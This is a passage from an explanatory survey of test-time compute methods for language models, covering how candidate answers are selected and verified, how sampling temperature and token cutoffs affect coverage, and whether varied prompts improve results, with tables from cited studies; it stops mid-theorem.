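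In pairwise comparison, the judge sees the problem with two candidates and picks the better one, rather than grading each separately. The program repeats this with other pairs and returns the candidate with the best record. If two solutions to a mathematics problem reach different answers, at least one must contain a mistake, and the judge can look for it where the solutions diverge.

The number of pairs to compare grows quickly with the number of candidates. With 128 candidates there are 8,128 pairs, so practical methods use a tournament or compare only some of the pairs. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested a pairwise method called V1 on programming problems, with GPT-OSS-20B. Whatever the number of candidates, accuracy levelled off as the method made more comparisons. On problems from HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition for students, accuracy remained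 far below coverage.

Showing the judge more candidates at once helped. SCORPIO compares candidates in groups of four. With 128 candidates per problem, it raised the highest accuracy on the HMMT problems by eight points over an earlier method. Random pairing also reduced the variation in results faster than V1's way of choosing pairs. But repeated comparisons, like repeated votes, can't correct a mistake the judge makes consistently.

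### Combining several verifiers

Several weak verifiers can be more accurate together than any one of them. A combined verifier converts their scores for each candidate to a common scale and adds them, preferably giving more weight to the more reliable verifiers. This works best when the verifiers make different mistakes.

Yue and Qu combined three verifiers that differed only in the random seed used to train them. With eight candidates per problem, the combinations scored 1.2 to 2.6 points higher than the average of the three used separately. The test had only 81 problems, so the gain was about one or two problems.

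According to *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection* (2026), earlier combinations also beat single verifiers, but they used only models, which tend to fail in the same ways. Shared mistakes also make it hard to decide how much weight to give each verifier. Without an answer key, a program might estimate a verifier's reliability from how often it agrees with the others, which would make verifiers that share mistakes look reliable. A test run or a rule-based check fails for different reasons than a model does, so adding one should help more than adding another model.

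### Merging candidates into a new answer

The methods described so far can't solve a problem when every candidate is wrong, but a model that reads several candidates and writes a new answer sometimes can. Suppose a problem asks for the sum of two counts whose correct values are 12 and 20. One candidate finds 12 and 18, and another finds 15 and 20. Their answers, 30 and 35, are both wrong, but a model that recognises the correct count in each can return 32.

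Merging can therefore, in principle, close more than 100% of the gap. It can also lose a correct answer that was among the candidates, for example by repeating a mistake that most of them share.

*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* tested RSA, a method that repeatedly has the model merge small groups of candidates into new ones. On programming problems, RSA's accuracy levelled off as computation increased, just as V1's did. Because the same model writes the new candidates, a misunderstanding shared by all the old ones is likely to carry over.

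Many systems both merge answers and select among them, which makes it hard to tell which step helped. *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding* (2026), a blog post, describes a system that summarises its attempts, selects among the summaries and then refines the work. Selection alone improved results by 5 to 6 points on SWE-Bench and 8 to 12 points on Terminal-Bench, so those gains are not evidence for merging.

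### Running the candidates

Running a program gives evidence about its correctness without relying on a model's evaluation. When a task has no tests, a model can write them, though they may be wrong too.

Brown (2025), in *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*, an Oxford master's thesis, used this approach to fix reported bugs from SWE-bench Verified. For each bug, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ten candidate patches, each with a test script meant to reproduce the bug. The system then ran every patch against all ten scripts. At least one patch was correct for 69.8% of the bugs. Brown compared several ways of choosing:

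| How the patch was chosen | Bugs fixed | Share of the gap between random choice and coverage |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 45.8% | 0% |
| A model reads all ten | 52.0% | 26% |
| The patch that passes most scripts | 53.0% | 30% |
| A model reads the three that pass most scripts | 55.6% | 41% |
| The same, but the model can write and run new tests | 57.4% | 48% |

This is the basis for the thesis's claim to have recovered about half the gap. Ordinary majority voting wasn't available as a baseline because two patches rarely match exactly. The closest equivalent is the vote by test scripts, and with that as the baseline, the best method closed 26% of the gap.

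The scripts and the model worked better together than either did alone. The scripts removed weak patches, which left the model with three to compare, and the new tests could then target the differences among them. Selection accounted for only about 6% of the system's $2,292 cost.

The method worked less well when Brown applied it to patches from five different systems. Coverage rose to 80.8%, but the chosen patches fixed 66.2% of the bugs, closing only 27% of the gap between random choice and coverage.

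A test helps to choose between two programs only if they behave differently on it. In *Test Time Scaling for Code Generation*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) therefore have a model write inputs on which two candidate programs produce different outputs. The system runs both programs on these inputs, and the model uses the results to choose between them.

### Can eight small attempts replace one large one?

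With good tests, a small model that makes several attempts can match a larger one that makes a single attempt. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, October 2026) showed this with two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. The system ran the smaller model's programs on the tests supplied with each task and picked one that passed. If several passed, it took the one with the highest average log-probability per token. A separate set of hidden tests then determined whether the program was correct.

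They also repeated the experiment with a compressed version of the small model and up to 50 attempts, using either the supplied tests or tests that the model wrote itself:

| Benchmark | 32B, one attempt | 7B, eight attempts, supplied tests | Compressed 7B, 50 attempts, supplied tests | Compressed 7B, 50 attempts, its own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 85.1% | 89.4% | 87.8% | 83.5% |
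| MBPP+ | 77.9% | 77.8% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.1% | 27.5% | 31.4% | 28.0% |
| BigCodeBench | 56.6% | 62.7% | 67.9% | 53.5% |

With eight attempts, the uncompressed 7B model clearly beat the larger one on two benchmarks and roughly tied on the other two. The lead on LiveCodeBench was less than one problem out of 175. The 7B model used about a quarter of the memory and was 1.3 to 5.9 times faster on an Nvidia B200 chip.

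On MBPP+, eight attempts took 1.73 times as long as one. A chip generating one answer spends much of its time moving the model's parameters from memory, and when it generates several answers in parallel, each transfer serves all of them. Whether several attempts by a small model take less time or energy than one by a larger model depends on the chip and on how many attempts the small model needs. A 3-billion-parameter model needed 16 attempts to match one attempt by a 14-billion-parameter model on LiveCodeBench, and on two Apple computers the 16 attempts took longer and used more energy.

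The comparison gives the large model only one attempt, although it could use the tests too. With eight attempts each, a 14-billion-parameter model solved 33.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems and the 7-billion-parameter model solved 27.5%. Repeated sampling is therefore most useful here to someone whose computer can't hold the larger model.

The supplied tests were also unusually helpful. BigCodeBench doesn't separate public tests from hidden ones, so Galanti and colleagues split each task's test suite, using one part to select answers and the other to grade them. In another experiment, they sampled a heavily compressed Qwen3.6-27B 50 times per task. Based on their figures, selecting with supplied tests closed 66% to 98% of the gap between a single attempt and coverage on the four benchmarks.

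Tests written by the model worked less well, and Galanti and colleagues sampled 500 programs per task to find out why. Sometimes a correct and an incorrect program passed exactly the same tests, so no rule based on those tests could tell them apart. This limited accuracy to 5.4 to 18.6 points below coverage, depending on the benchmark, and the selection rule scored another 4.3 to 7.7 points below that limit. Better tests would have helped more on BigCodeBench, where the tests couldn't distinguish many of the programs. On LiveCodeBench, 57% of the tasks had no correct program among the 500 samples, so better tests couldn't have helped with those.

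### Why formal proof removes the selection problem

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms or from results already proved. An accepted proof therefore establishes the stated theorem, no matter how unusual the argument is or how many other attempts failed. Choosing any accepted proof makes accuracy equal to coverage.

Coverage remains a problem, since a model has to find a proof and write it in the formal language. Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, because a checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. But they only have to do this once per theorem, whereas a judge of informal proofs has to examine every candidate. A checker can also verify intermediate results separately, so a new proof can combine verified parts of several failed attempts.

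On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The proof's validity doesn't depend on how many agents agreed with it or on a model's judgement. The agents may have divided up the work or shared findings, so their number can't be used to calculate how often an independent attempt would succeed.

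## What does more randomness in sampling do?

Raising the temperature is a more common way to get varied candidates than changing the prompt. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be sampled at every step, so the model can produce answers it would otherwise almost never give. Past some point, it also makes each candidate less likely to be correct.

### How temperature changes the next token

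Before each token, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The software divides each logit z by the temperature T and turns the results into probabilities:

probability of token i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

The sum runs over all tokens. Suppose there are only three, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 0.5, the first has probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e² + 1), which is 54.6/63.0, or 86.7%.

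| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% |
| B | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% |
| C | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% |

The temperature T changes the ratios between tokens' probabilities but never how the tokens rank by probability. For any two tokens, the ratio is e raised to the difference in their logits divided by T.

A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and usually nearly all of them would be nonsense as the next token. Suppose one token fits and 50,000 others don't, each with a logit 15 lower. At T = 1, the tokens that don't fit have a combined probability of 1.5%. This rises to 69% at T = 1.5 and 97% at T = 2. Quality can therefore collapse over a narrow range of temperatures.

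Small error rates also add up over a long solution. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being bad, a solution of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one bad token, though the model sometimes recovers from it.

### Why the best temperature can rise with the number of samples

Suppose half the problems in a test are easy and half are hard. At a lower temperature, a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.6 on an easy problem. On a hard problem, the probability is only 0.001, because the model nearly always starts in the same wrong way. At a higher temperature, the probabilities are 0.4 on an easy problem and 0.02 on a hard one.

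| Samples per problem | Coverage, lower temperature | Coverage, higher temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 21% |
| 10 | 50% | 59% |
| 100 | 55% | 93% |

The lower temperature is better for up to four samples. With more samples, the model solves nearly all the easy problems at either temperature, so any difference between the two comes from the hard problems.

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured this in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* on four models and three benchmarks. They used between 16 and 38 temperatures and typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each. The table shows estimated coverage for one of the models, Mistral 7B Instruct, on programming problems from LiveCodeBench. It includes only the 359 problems that the model solves at least once in a thousand attempts at each problem's best temperature.

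| Temperature | 1 sample | 16 samples | 256 samples | 512 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17.8% | 26.6% | 34.9% | 37.3% |
| 0.3 | 18.6% | 38.0% | 60.8% | 66.0% |
| 0.9 | 15.4% | 47.4% | 82.2% | 89.0% |
| 1.5 | 5.2% | 27.3% | 58.5% | 65.9% |

Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.9 lowered single-attempt accuracy by about three points and raised coverage at 512 samples by 23 points. At 1.5, a single attempt succeeded less than a third as often as at 0.3, but coverage at 512 samples was almost the same.

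Orly and colleagues also prove which problems matter most for a given number of samples. An additional sample helps most on a problem whose single-attempt success rate is about 1/k, so with 100 samples the choice of temperature mostly affects problems with rates near 0.01. As k grows, the problems that matter get harder, and harder problems tended to have higher best temperatures. (This leaves out the many easy problems that the model solves best at a temperature close to zero.)

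But the best temperature doesn't always rise with the number of samples. GPT-OSS-20B did best on LiveCodeBench at 0.8 or 0.9 whether it had one sample or 1,024, and Qwen3-0.6B did best at 0.7 throughout. The best temperature can also be far above the usual settings. On difficult questions from Hi-ToM, a multiple-choice test about what characters in a story believe, Qwen3-8B did best between 2.5 and 3.0.

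### Why voting and best-of-n can need different temperatures

Suppose a higher temperature lowers the probability of the right answer from 40% to 5%. With 100 samples, coverage is still over 99%, so a perfect verifier would still almost always find a right answer. A majority vote would usually fail if any wrong answer had a probability clearly above 5%. But a higher temperature can help a majority vote if it spreads the probability of a common wrong answer across many different answers.

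Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, looked for the best temperatures for 13 models on each of two tasks, with 128 samples per problem. For 200 problems from MATH, they took a majority vote. For 100 programming problems from MBPP, they counted a problem as solved if any program passed the tests, which is best-of-n with a perfect verifier. Four models did both tasks. The table shows the range of temperatures at which each came within two points of its best result:

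| Model | Voting, MATH | Perfect verifier, MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5–0.7 | 0.5–0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.3–0.7 | 0.7–1.1 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.3–0.7 | 0.5–0.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.5–0.7 | 0.7–0.9 |

The ranges for the perfect verifier reach higher in every case, but the ranges come from different tasks as well as different selection rules. Using MATH alone, Du and colleagues estimate the difference at only about 0.1. With a reward model in place of a perfect verifier, the difference could be even smaller or reversed, because a higher temperature produces more wrong candidates that the reward model might overrate.

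The best temperature for voting also rose with the number of samples, at least up to about 32. It was higher for models trained on the task. Du and colleagues suggest 0.9 to 1.1 for those models and 0.5 to 0.7 for general-purpose ones.

They also propose a way to choose a temperature without an answer key, using entropy, which measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and grows as more tokens become plausible. As the temperature rises, the average entropy of a model's output increases slowly at first and then sharply.

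Du and colleagues found that jump only when the model continued from its own randomly sampled text. When they made it follow text it had written with greedy decoding, entropy stayed low even at high temperatures, so a flatter distribution doesn't fully explain the jump. Their explanation is that one unsuitable token makes another more likely, so errors multiply beyond a certain temperature. A simple simulation with this rule produced a similar curve.

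The proposed temperature is the entropy turning point, where the curve of the logarithm of entropy against temperature changes from bending downwards to bending upwards. Voting uses this temperature, and best-of-n uses a temperature 0.1 higher. Generating text at each temperature for a sample of about 40 problems is enough to estimate the turning point.

On MATH, the method picked a temperature within the best range for 12 of the 13 models, and on MBPP for 11 of 13. Its average loss compared with the best temperature was 0.3 points on MATH and 0.6 on MBPP. Using a fixed temperature for all models lost an average of 0.8 points on MATH (at temperature 0.7) and 0.9 points on MBPP (at temperature 0.9). On tests of 200 and 100 problems, the method's advantage is about one problem or less per model. It would be mainly useful for an unfamiliar model or task, where nobody knows which fixed temperature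 to choose.

### Pooling answers from many temperatures

If the best temperature differs between problems, one run could use several. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025) tested this with four Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks. For each problem, each model generated 1,024 answers at each of 12 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one greedy answer. Pooling all of these answers raised coverage by an average of 7.3 points over the 1,024 answers at temperature 0.6 alone.

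On AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, the results were:

| Model | Solved at 0.6 | Solved at any temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 18 | 22 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14 | 15 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 6 | 11 |

The pooled runs had 12 times as many answers, so they would have covered more problems even if temperature made no difference. A problem with a success rate of 0.0003 at every temperature has a 26% chance of being solved in 1,024 attempts and a 97% chance in 12,288.

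Wu and colleagues give an example of a problem that seems to need a particular temperature. It asks how many times sin(7π sin(5x)) equals zero between 0 and 2π. Qwen3-4B solved it twice in 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and never at 0.9. If the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at every temperature, the run at 0.9 would still have had no successes about 13% of the time. Across 11 other temperatures, the chance of at least one run with no successes would be 80%.

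They also read the answers and found that the correct ones at 0.7 reduced the problem to sin(5x) = k/7 and counted the solutions, while none of the answers at 0.9 did. This adds little, because they describe that reduction as essentially the only way to solve the problem, so if no answer at 0.9 was correct, it isn't surprising that none used it.

Their better evidence is a control run with the same model on AIME 2025, in which they drew 13,312 answers per problem at a temperature of 0.7. This run produced correct final answers to some problems that had remained unsolved after 1,024 attempts. But GPT-5 compared the reasoning with human solutions and classified these answers as guesses, so Wu and colleagues counted no additional problems as solved. They used the same check on rarely solved AIME problems in the main experiment. The pooled answers solved two more problems than this control.

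The number of samples can't explain that result, but it is a difference of only two problems, from one model on one small test. The result also suggests that about half of this model's four-problem gain came from using a temperature of 0.6 as the baseline, since 0.7 alone solved two more problems than 0.6. A control with 13,000 samples at several temperatures, on a few hundred problems, would be much more convincing.

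The largest gain was 18 points, for Qwen3-1.7B on Hi-ToM. Hi-ToM questions have 15 options, so a higher temperature can raise coverage simply by spreading the model's guesses over more of them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that weaker models sometimes answer these questions correctly for the wrong reasons. Without Hi-ToM, the average gain is 6.6 points.

Most of the extra computation was wasted. Answers found at low temperatures generally also appeared at higher ones, so Wu and colleagues could leave out temperatures 0.1 to 0.3. They also stopped sampling a problem early if the same answer made up at least 80% of the samples at every temperature. Together, these changes reduced computation by an average of 27% to 46%, depending on the model. Coverage was unchanged on the mathematics and programming tests, but Qwen3-1.7B's fell from 55% to 42% on Hi-ToM, where it often repeated the same wrong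 answer.

### Is one well-chosen temperature enough?

Orly and colleagues compare sampling at a mix of temperatures with sampling at a single temperature, using the same total number of samples. Their basic argument uses two equally important problems with different best temperatures. The model solves each problem with probability a at that problem's best temperature and almost never at the other problem's best temperature. At a temperature in between, it solves each with probability b.

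If half of the k samples use each problem's best temperature, each problem gets only k/2 useful attempts, and the chance that they all fail is about e^(−ak/2). If all k samples use the temperature in between, every attempt is useful for both problems, and the chance that they all fail is about e^(−bk). Splitting the samples is therefore better only if a is more than twice b.

Suppose two problems have different best temperatures, and one sample solves each problem with probability a at its own best temperature and b at a compromise temperature. With a = 0.02, splitting 100 samples evenly between the two best temperatures solves each problem 64% of the time, assuming neither temperature helps with the other problem. Drawing all 100 at the compromise temperature solves each problem 78% of the time if b = 0.015, but only 39% of the time if b = 0.005. In practice, one problem's best temperature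 usually helps somewhat with the other. If success rates fall away from their peaks along bell curves, splitting works better than the compromise once a is more than about 1.65 times b.

Whether mixing helps therefore depends on how often problems of similar difficulty can share a temperature and still keep at least about half of their success rates. Most problems could, and in each difficulty group on Hi-ToM, a single temperature achieved this for at least 83% of the problems. The share was lower among the hardest MATH-500 problems, falling as low as 33% for one model.

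The researchers then calculated the best possible division of samples among all the temperatures they had tested. These are the results for 256 samples per problem on LiveCodeBench:

| Model | Even split over all temperatures | Best single temperature | Best possible split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 75.9% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% |

For these two models, the best split was never more than 0.1 points better than the best single temperature at any sample size up to 512. But the single temperature has to be chosen for the number of samples. With Mistral, any one temperature used for all sample sizes did about 10% worse than the best split at one or more of them.

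This is evidence against mixing temperatures when there are some problems with known answers to tune on. The tuning set doesn't have to match the real problems closely. When Orly and colleagues distorted the mix of difficulties, the temperatures they chose usually still gave coverage within 10% of the best.

When tuning isn't possible, splitting the samples evenly across temperatures is a reasonable fallback, because at least some of them will be drawn at a suitable temperature. The even split in the table did worse than it needed to because it included temperatures up to 2.0, where Mistral solved almost nothing. Wu and colleagues stopped at 1.2.

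The two studies cover different numbers of samples, so they don't contradict each other. Orly and colleagues went up to 1,024 samples and excluded problems that a model solved less than once in a thousand attempts even at the best temperature. With 12,000 samples, those problems matter most. Harder problems share good temperatures less often, so mixing temperatures may well help at that scale. However, the only comparison with roughly equal numbers of samples is Wu and colleagues' control run.

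### Cutting off unlikely tokens

A high temperature worsens answers mainly by raising the chance of drawing one of the thousands of unsuitable tokens, so software often removes the least likely tokens before drawing one. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 90%. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction, such as a tenth, of the most likely token's probability.

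If the software applies the temperature first, top-p and min-p keep more tokens as the temperature rises. In the example with 50,000 unsuitable tokens, a min-p of 0.1 removes them all at T = 2 but keeps them all at T = 10, because each then has 22% of the top token's probability.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, propose a cutoff that doesn't depend on the temperature T. Their method sorts the logits from highest to lowest and looks for a steep drop. It divides the drop after the first token by 1, the drop after the second by 2 and so on, and cuts at the largest result. If the logits are 12, 11.5, 6 and 5.5, the results are 0.5, 2.75 and 0.17, so it keeps two tokens. Dividing every logit by T shrinks all the drops by the same factor, so the largest result stays at the same position.

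They tested the method on GSM8K with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows the accuracy of a single answer:

| Temperature | Top-p | Min-p | Min-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.3% | 75.4% | 77.4% |
| 2 | 46.6% | 62.7% | 76.7% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 28.8% | 76.0% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 74.8% |

At ordinary temperatures, the choice of cutoff rule hardly matters. At T = 1, Qwen3-4B scored 59.2% on MATH-500 with min-k and 60.6% with min-p.

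Min-k's steady accuracy at high temperatures doesn't show that it improves coverage. At T = 10, the remaining tokens are almost equally likely, so accuracy could stay near 75% only if the cutoff usually left a single token or several that worked about equally well. If it left a single token, the answers would vary little, and if it left several, they might differ mainly in wording. A strict cutoff can also remove an unlikely token that a rare correct solution needs. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this risk for obscure facts, and it would matter most when many samples are drawn.

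### Varying the expert sub-networks

Randomness can also enter before the model computes its logits, through the choice of expert sub-networks. Each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts, and a router picks eight for each token.

In *Certain Head, Uncertain Tail*, Chen and colleagues found that using about half the normal number of experts barely changed accuracy with greedy decoding but clearly lowered coverage over many samples. The router's scores fell steeply over the first few experts, then stayed nearly flat. Their method, Expert-Sample, therefore always keeps the top experts and picks the rest partly at random. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it keeps the top five and draws the other three from those ranked sixth to 32nd. The token temperature stays at an ordinary 0.7, and generation speed changes by less than 1%.

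Coverage with 64 samples was on average 4.3 points higher than with ordinary sampling across 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Best-of-n accuracy with 32 samples also rose by an average of 4.3 points across 20 combinations, so best-of-n selected some of the extra correct answers.

Chen and colleagues also compared Expert-Sample with sampling at a temperature of 1.3. On competition problems that Qwen3-30B-A3B usually solved, the higher temperature lowered the success rate by 2.6 points, while Expert-Sample lowered it by 0.1. They then tried 13 problems that the model had failed in all 32 ordinary attempts. In another 32 attempts, the model solved four of them with Expert-Sample and one with the higher temperature.

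A second batch of 32 ordinary attempts might also have solved some of those 13, but that comparison is missing. The high-temperature runs also used much looser token cutoffs, so they tested two changes at once. Since the best temperature can depend on the number of samples, a fairer comparison would use a temperature tuned for 32 or 64 samples, perhaps between 0.7 and 1.3. The results support adding Expert-Sample to ordinary sampling, which takes little extra compute, but they don't show that it beats a well-chosen temperature.

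### Perturbing the weights

A more drastic option is to make copies of the model and add different small random numbers to each copy's weights. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, did this with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models had a larger share of altered copies that beat the original on a given task. Most copies were specialists, and those that improved most on one task tended to get worse at others.

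RandOpt makes thousands of copies of the model with different weights, tests each on problems with known answers and keeps the best, usually 50. Each remaining copy answers a new problem once, using greedy decoding, and a majority vote picks the final answer. Because greedy decoding adds no randomness, the variety in the answers comes only from the weights. RandOpt needs labelled problems and thousands of trial runs, so it is closer to training than to ordinary sampling.

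On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 79.8% with one answer, and RandOpt scored 87.1% with 50. Part of this gain comes from voting, which also helps models trained in conventional ways. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, three standard training methods each reached about 79% with a 50-answer vote. But when Gan and Isola trained a single model to imitate the 50 copies, it scored 84.3% on GSM8K without a vote, so the selected copies also contributed to the gain.

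Some of RandOpt's gain came from formatting. In a separate GSM8K test with a strict grader, RandOpt reached 86.7%. Of that, 19.0 points came from problems where the original model had found the right number but written it in a form the grader rejected, and 12.3 points came from problems it had answered wrongly. About three fifths of the improvement therefore came from surface diversity. Gan and Isola acknowledge this, and found that a standard training method also owed a large part of its gain to formatting.

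Good copies may also be hard to find. In *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, Lžičař compared ways of searching for them on Countdown with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, giving each the same total number of queries. Restricting the search to fewer directions of change did better than the broader search in two of four trials and worse in the other two. Choosing copies by their scores on the test itself gave better results, but that requires already having the answers.

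## Does rewording or varying the prompt help?

Rewording the prompt changes the model's next-token probabilities, while adjusting the temperature changes how the software samples from them. Users can also reword a prompt on commercial services that don't let them adjust decoding settings.

Suppose the original prompt is "Write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list." Researchers have tried at least six kinds of change that leave the task the same:

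| Change | What the model might receive |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Given a list of numbers, write a function that keeps those above zero." |
| Back-translation | The prompt after translation into Chinese and back: "Write a function to return positive numbers from the list." |
| Assigned role | "You are a perfectionist who checks every line twice," then the prompt |
| Added instruction | "Keep the code as short as you can," then the prompt |
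| Irrelevant text | Two lines of Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky", then the prompt |
| Changed worked examples | A different set of solved problems, then the prompt |

A prompt can also supply a plan for solving the particular problem, which is a larger change and the subject of the next section.

### When mixing prompts pays

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability 0.1 under one wording and 0.5 under another, and the user doesn't know which is better. If the user draws one sample from each wording, both fail 45% of the time (0.9 × 0.5). If the user instead picks one wording at random and draws both samples from it, both fail 53% of the time on average (81% with the worse wording and 25% with the better one).

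| Total samples | All from one wording, picked at random | Half from each | All from the better wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% fail | 45% fail | 25% fail |
| 10 | 17% fail | 1.8% fail | 0.1% fail |

When the two wordings have different success rates, splitting the samples evenly between them always fails less often, on average, than picking one wording at random. This is because the failure rate from splitting is the geometric mean of the two wordings' failure rates, which is below their ordinary mean. But a user normally starts with an original wording. With two samples, splitting raises the failure rate from 25% to 45% if that wording is the better one, and lowers it from 81% to 45% if it is the worse one.

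The best wording can differ from problem to problem within a benchmark. If one wording is better on half the problems and a second is better on the other half, taking two samples with the same wording leaves 53% of problems unsolved, while taking one sample with each leaves 45%. The benefit of mixing wordings therefore depends on how much the effect of wording varies between problems, and on whether the altered prompts are about as good on average as the original.

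### Paraphrasing moves success rates in both directions

In *Paraphrase and Solve*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 paraphrase problems from GSM8K and then solve each version 40 times. The paraphrase raised the success rate by more than 25 points on 11.7% of the problems and lowered it by more than 25 points on 13%. Chance alone would produce changes that large on only about 1% of problems in each direction. On one problem, the success rate went from 5% to 100%.

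They then tested majority voting with 40 answers per problem, drawn from the original wording, from one paraphrase or from eight paraphrases with five answers each. These are GPT-3.5's results on four sets of mathematics problems:

| Benchmark | Original wording | One paraphrase | Eight paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.3% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| AQuA | 66.9% | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| MATH | 59.0% | 55.0% | 59.5% |
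| MMLU (mathematics) | 52.8% | 48.4% | 55.6% |

Using eight paraphrases of the prompt scored 4.5 to 7.2 points higher than using one paraphrase, but only 0.5 to 3.0 points higher than using the original wording. More than half of the gain from variety therefore only offset the loss from paraphrasing. The eight didn't include the original wording, and including it might have helped.

Zhou and colleagues report much larger gains on hard problems, which they define as those the model solved at most half the time with the original wording. That definition favours paraphrasing because it selects problems on which the original wording did badly, so the gains over all problems are a fairer measure. Llama-2-70B's accuracy on MATH rose from 10.5% to 28.1% with eight paraphrases, but it was already 24.6% with one, so most of the improvement didn't come from variety.

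Paraphrases generally did better when the model was first given eight examples of rewordings that had raised success rates by at least 30 points. Finding such examples requires problems with known answers. With this method and four worked solutions in the prompt, GPT-4 gained zero to four points on samples of 100 problems.

### Roles and selected prompts

In an earlier study, *Diversity of Thought Improves Reasoning Abilities of LLMs*, Naik, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) varied the prompt more drastically. They asked a model to propose roles, such as thinking like Alan Turing, and approaches, such as working backwards. They tried combinations of these on fewer than 20 validation problems, kept the best few and took a majority vote over one answer from each.

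On AQuA's algebra problems, without worked examples, GPT-3.5 scored 59.0% with one answer, 63.4% with an ordinary vote over five and 72.8% with five different prompts. The prompts varied in role and approach, but Naik and colleagues had also already selected them for accuracy, so the gain of more than nine points over ordinary voting may partly reflect better prompts. A comparison with five samples from the single best prompt would have separated the effect of variety from that of prompt quality. The method did little on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, where GPT-4 went from 81.6% to 81.7%.

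*Dipper* (2024) automates the choice of prompts. A model writes a large pool of them, and the program selects a subset for diversity and quality, with quality measured on problems set aside for the purpose. This removes some bad prompts before the user samples answers from them.

### Up to 100 samples from altered prompts

Coverage gives prompt variation a better chance than voting does. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, measured coverage with up to 100 samples per problem. For programming, they had ChatGPT write 13 roles and ten instructions, and added one to each prompt. GPT-4o-mini's results on the simple programming tasks of MBPP were:

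| Change to the prompt | Coverage with 100 samples |
|---|---|
| None | 82.1% |
| Nonsense verse | 81.6% |
| Role | 82.6% |
| Instruction | 89.9% |

On roughly 400 problems, prompts with roles covered about two more problems than ordinary sampling, prompts with nonsense verse about two fewer, and prompts with instructions about 31 more. The verse is a useful control because it shows that changing the prompt isn't enough by itself to improve coverage. But several of the successful instructions ask for more than new wording. One requires a functional programming style, and another asks the model to write tests before the program. Such instructions can change the method the model uses, and *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) found that covering more methods helps even when the number of samples is fixed.

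Paraphrasing and back-translation isolate the effect of wording better. Wang and colleagues tried both on HumanEval with ten samples per problem. Their gains are relative, so an increase in coverage from 80% to 88% would count as 10%. The best form of paraphrasing raised coverage by 6.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, 7.0% for GPT-3.5, 8.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. Back-translation through Chinese raised it by 5.7% for GPT-4o-mini.

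The paraphrasing figures probably somewhat overstate what a user would get. For each model, they come from the best of three arrangements, in which the model itself, another model or a pool of four models reworded the problem. Choosing the best arrangement after seeing the scores on 164 problems favours lucky results. A stronger model's rewording may also make the task clearer, which would help even without any variety.

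HumanEval leaves little room for improvement at larger sample sizes. Ordinary sampling from GPT-4o-mini covered 149 of its 164 problems (90.9%) with 100 samples. That run used a temperature of 0.6, as the main experiments generally did, although a higher temperature often suits large numbers of samples.

Wang and colleagues therefore also tried five temperatures from 0 to 1.4 on HumanEval. Higher temperatures generally improved ordinary sampling, and the best result with added instructions was 2.6% above the best result without them, a difference of about four problems. This is the fairest comparison in the study because both methods could use their best temperature. Rewording therefore seems to help beyond what temperature alone can do, but the extra benefit on this test was small.

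### What the theorem assumes

Wang and colleagues also give a theorem for a program that draws a new prompt at random for each sample. Let U_N be the share of problems still unsolved after N samples from the original prompt, and U_∞ the share that this prompt never solves. Let V_N and V_∞ be the same quantities for the varied prompts. The theorem states:

V_N ≤ (U_N − U_∞) / (1 + C_N) + V_∞

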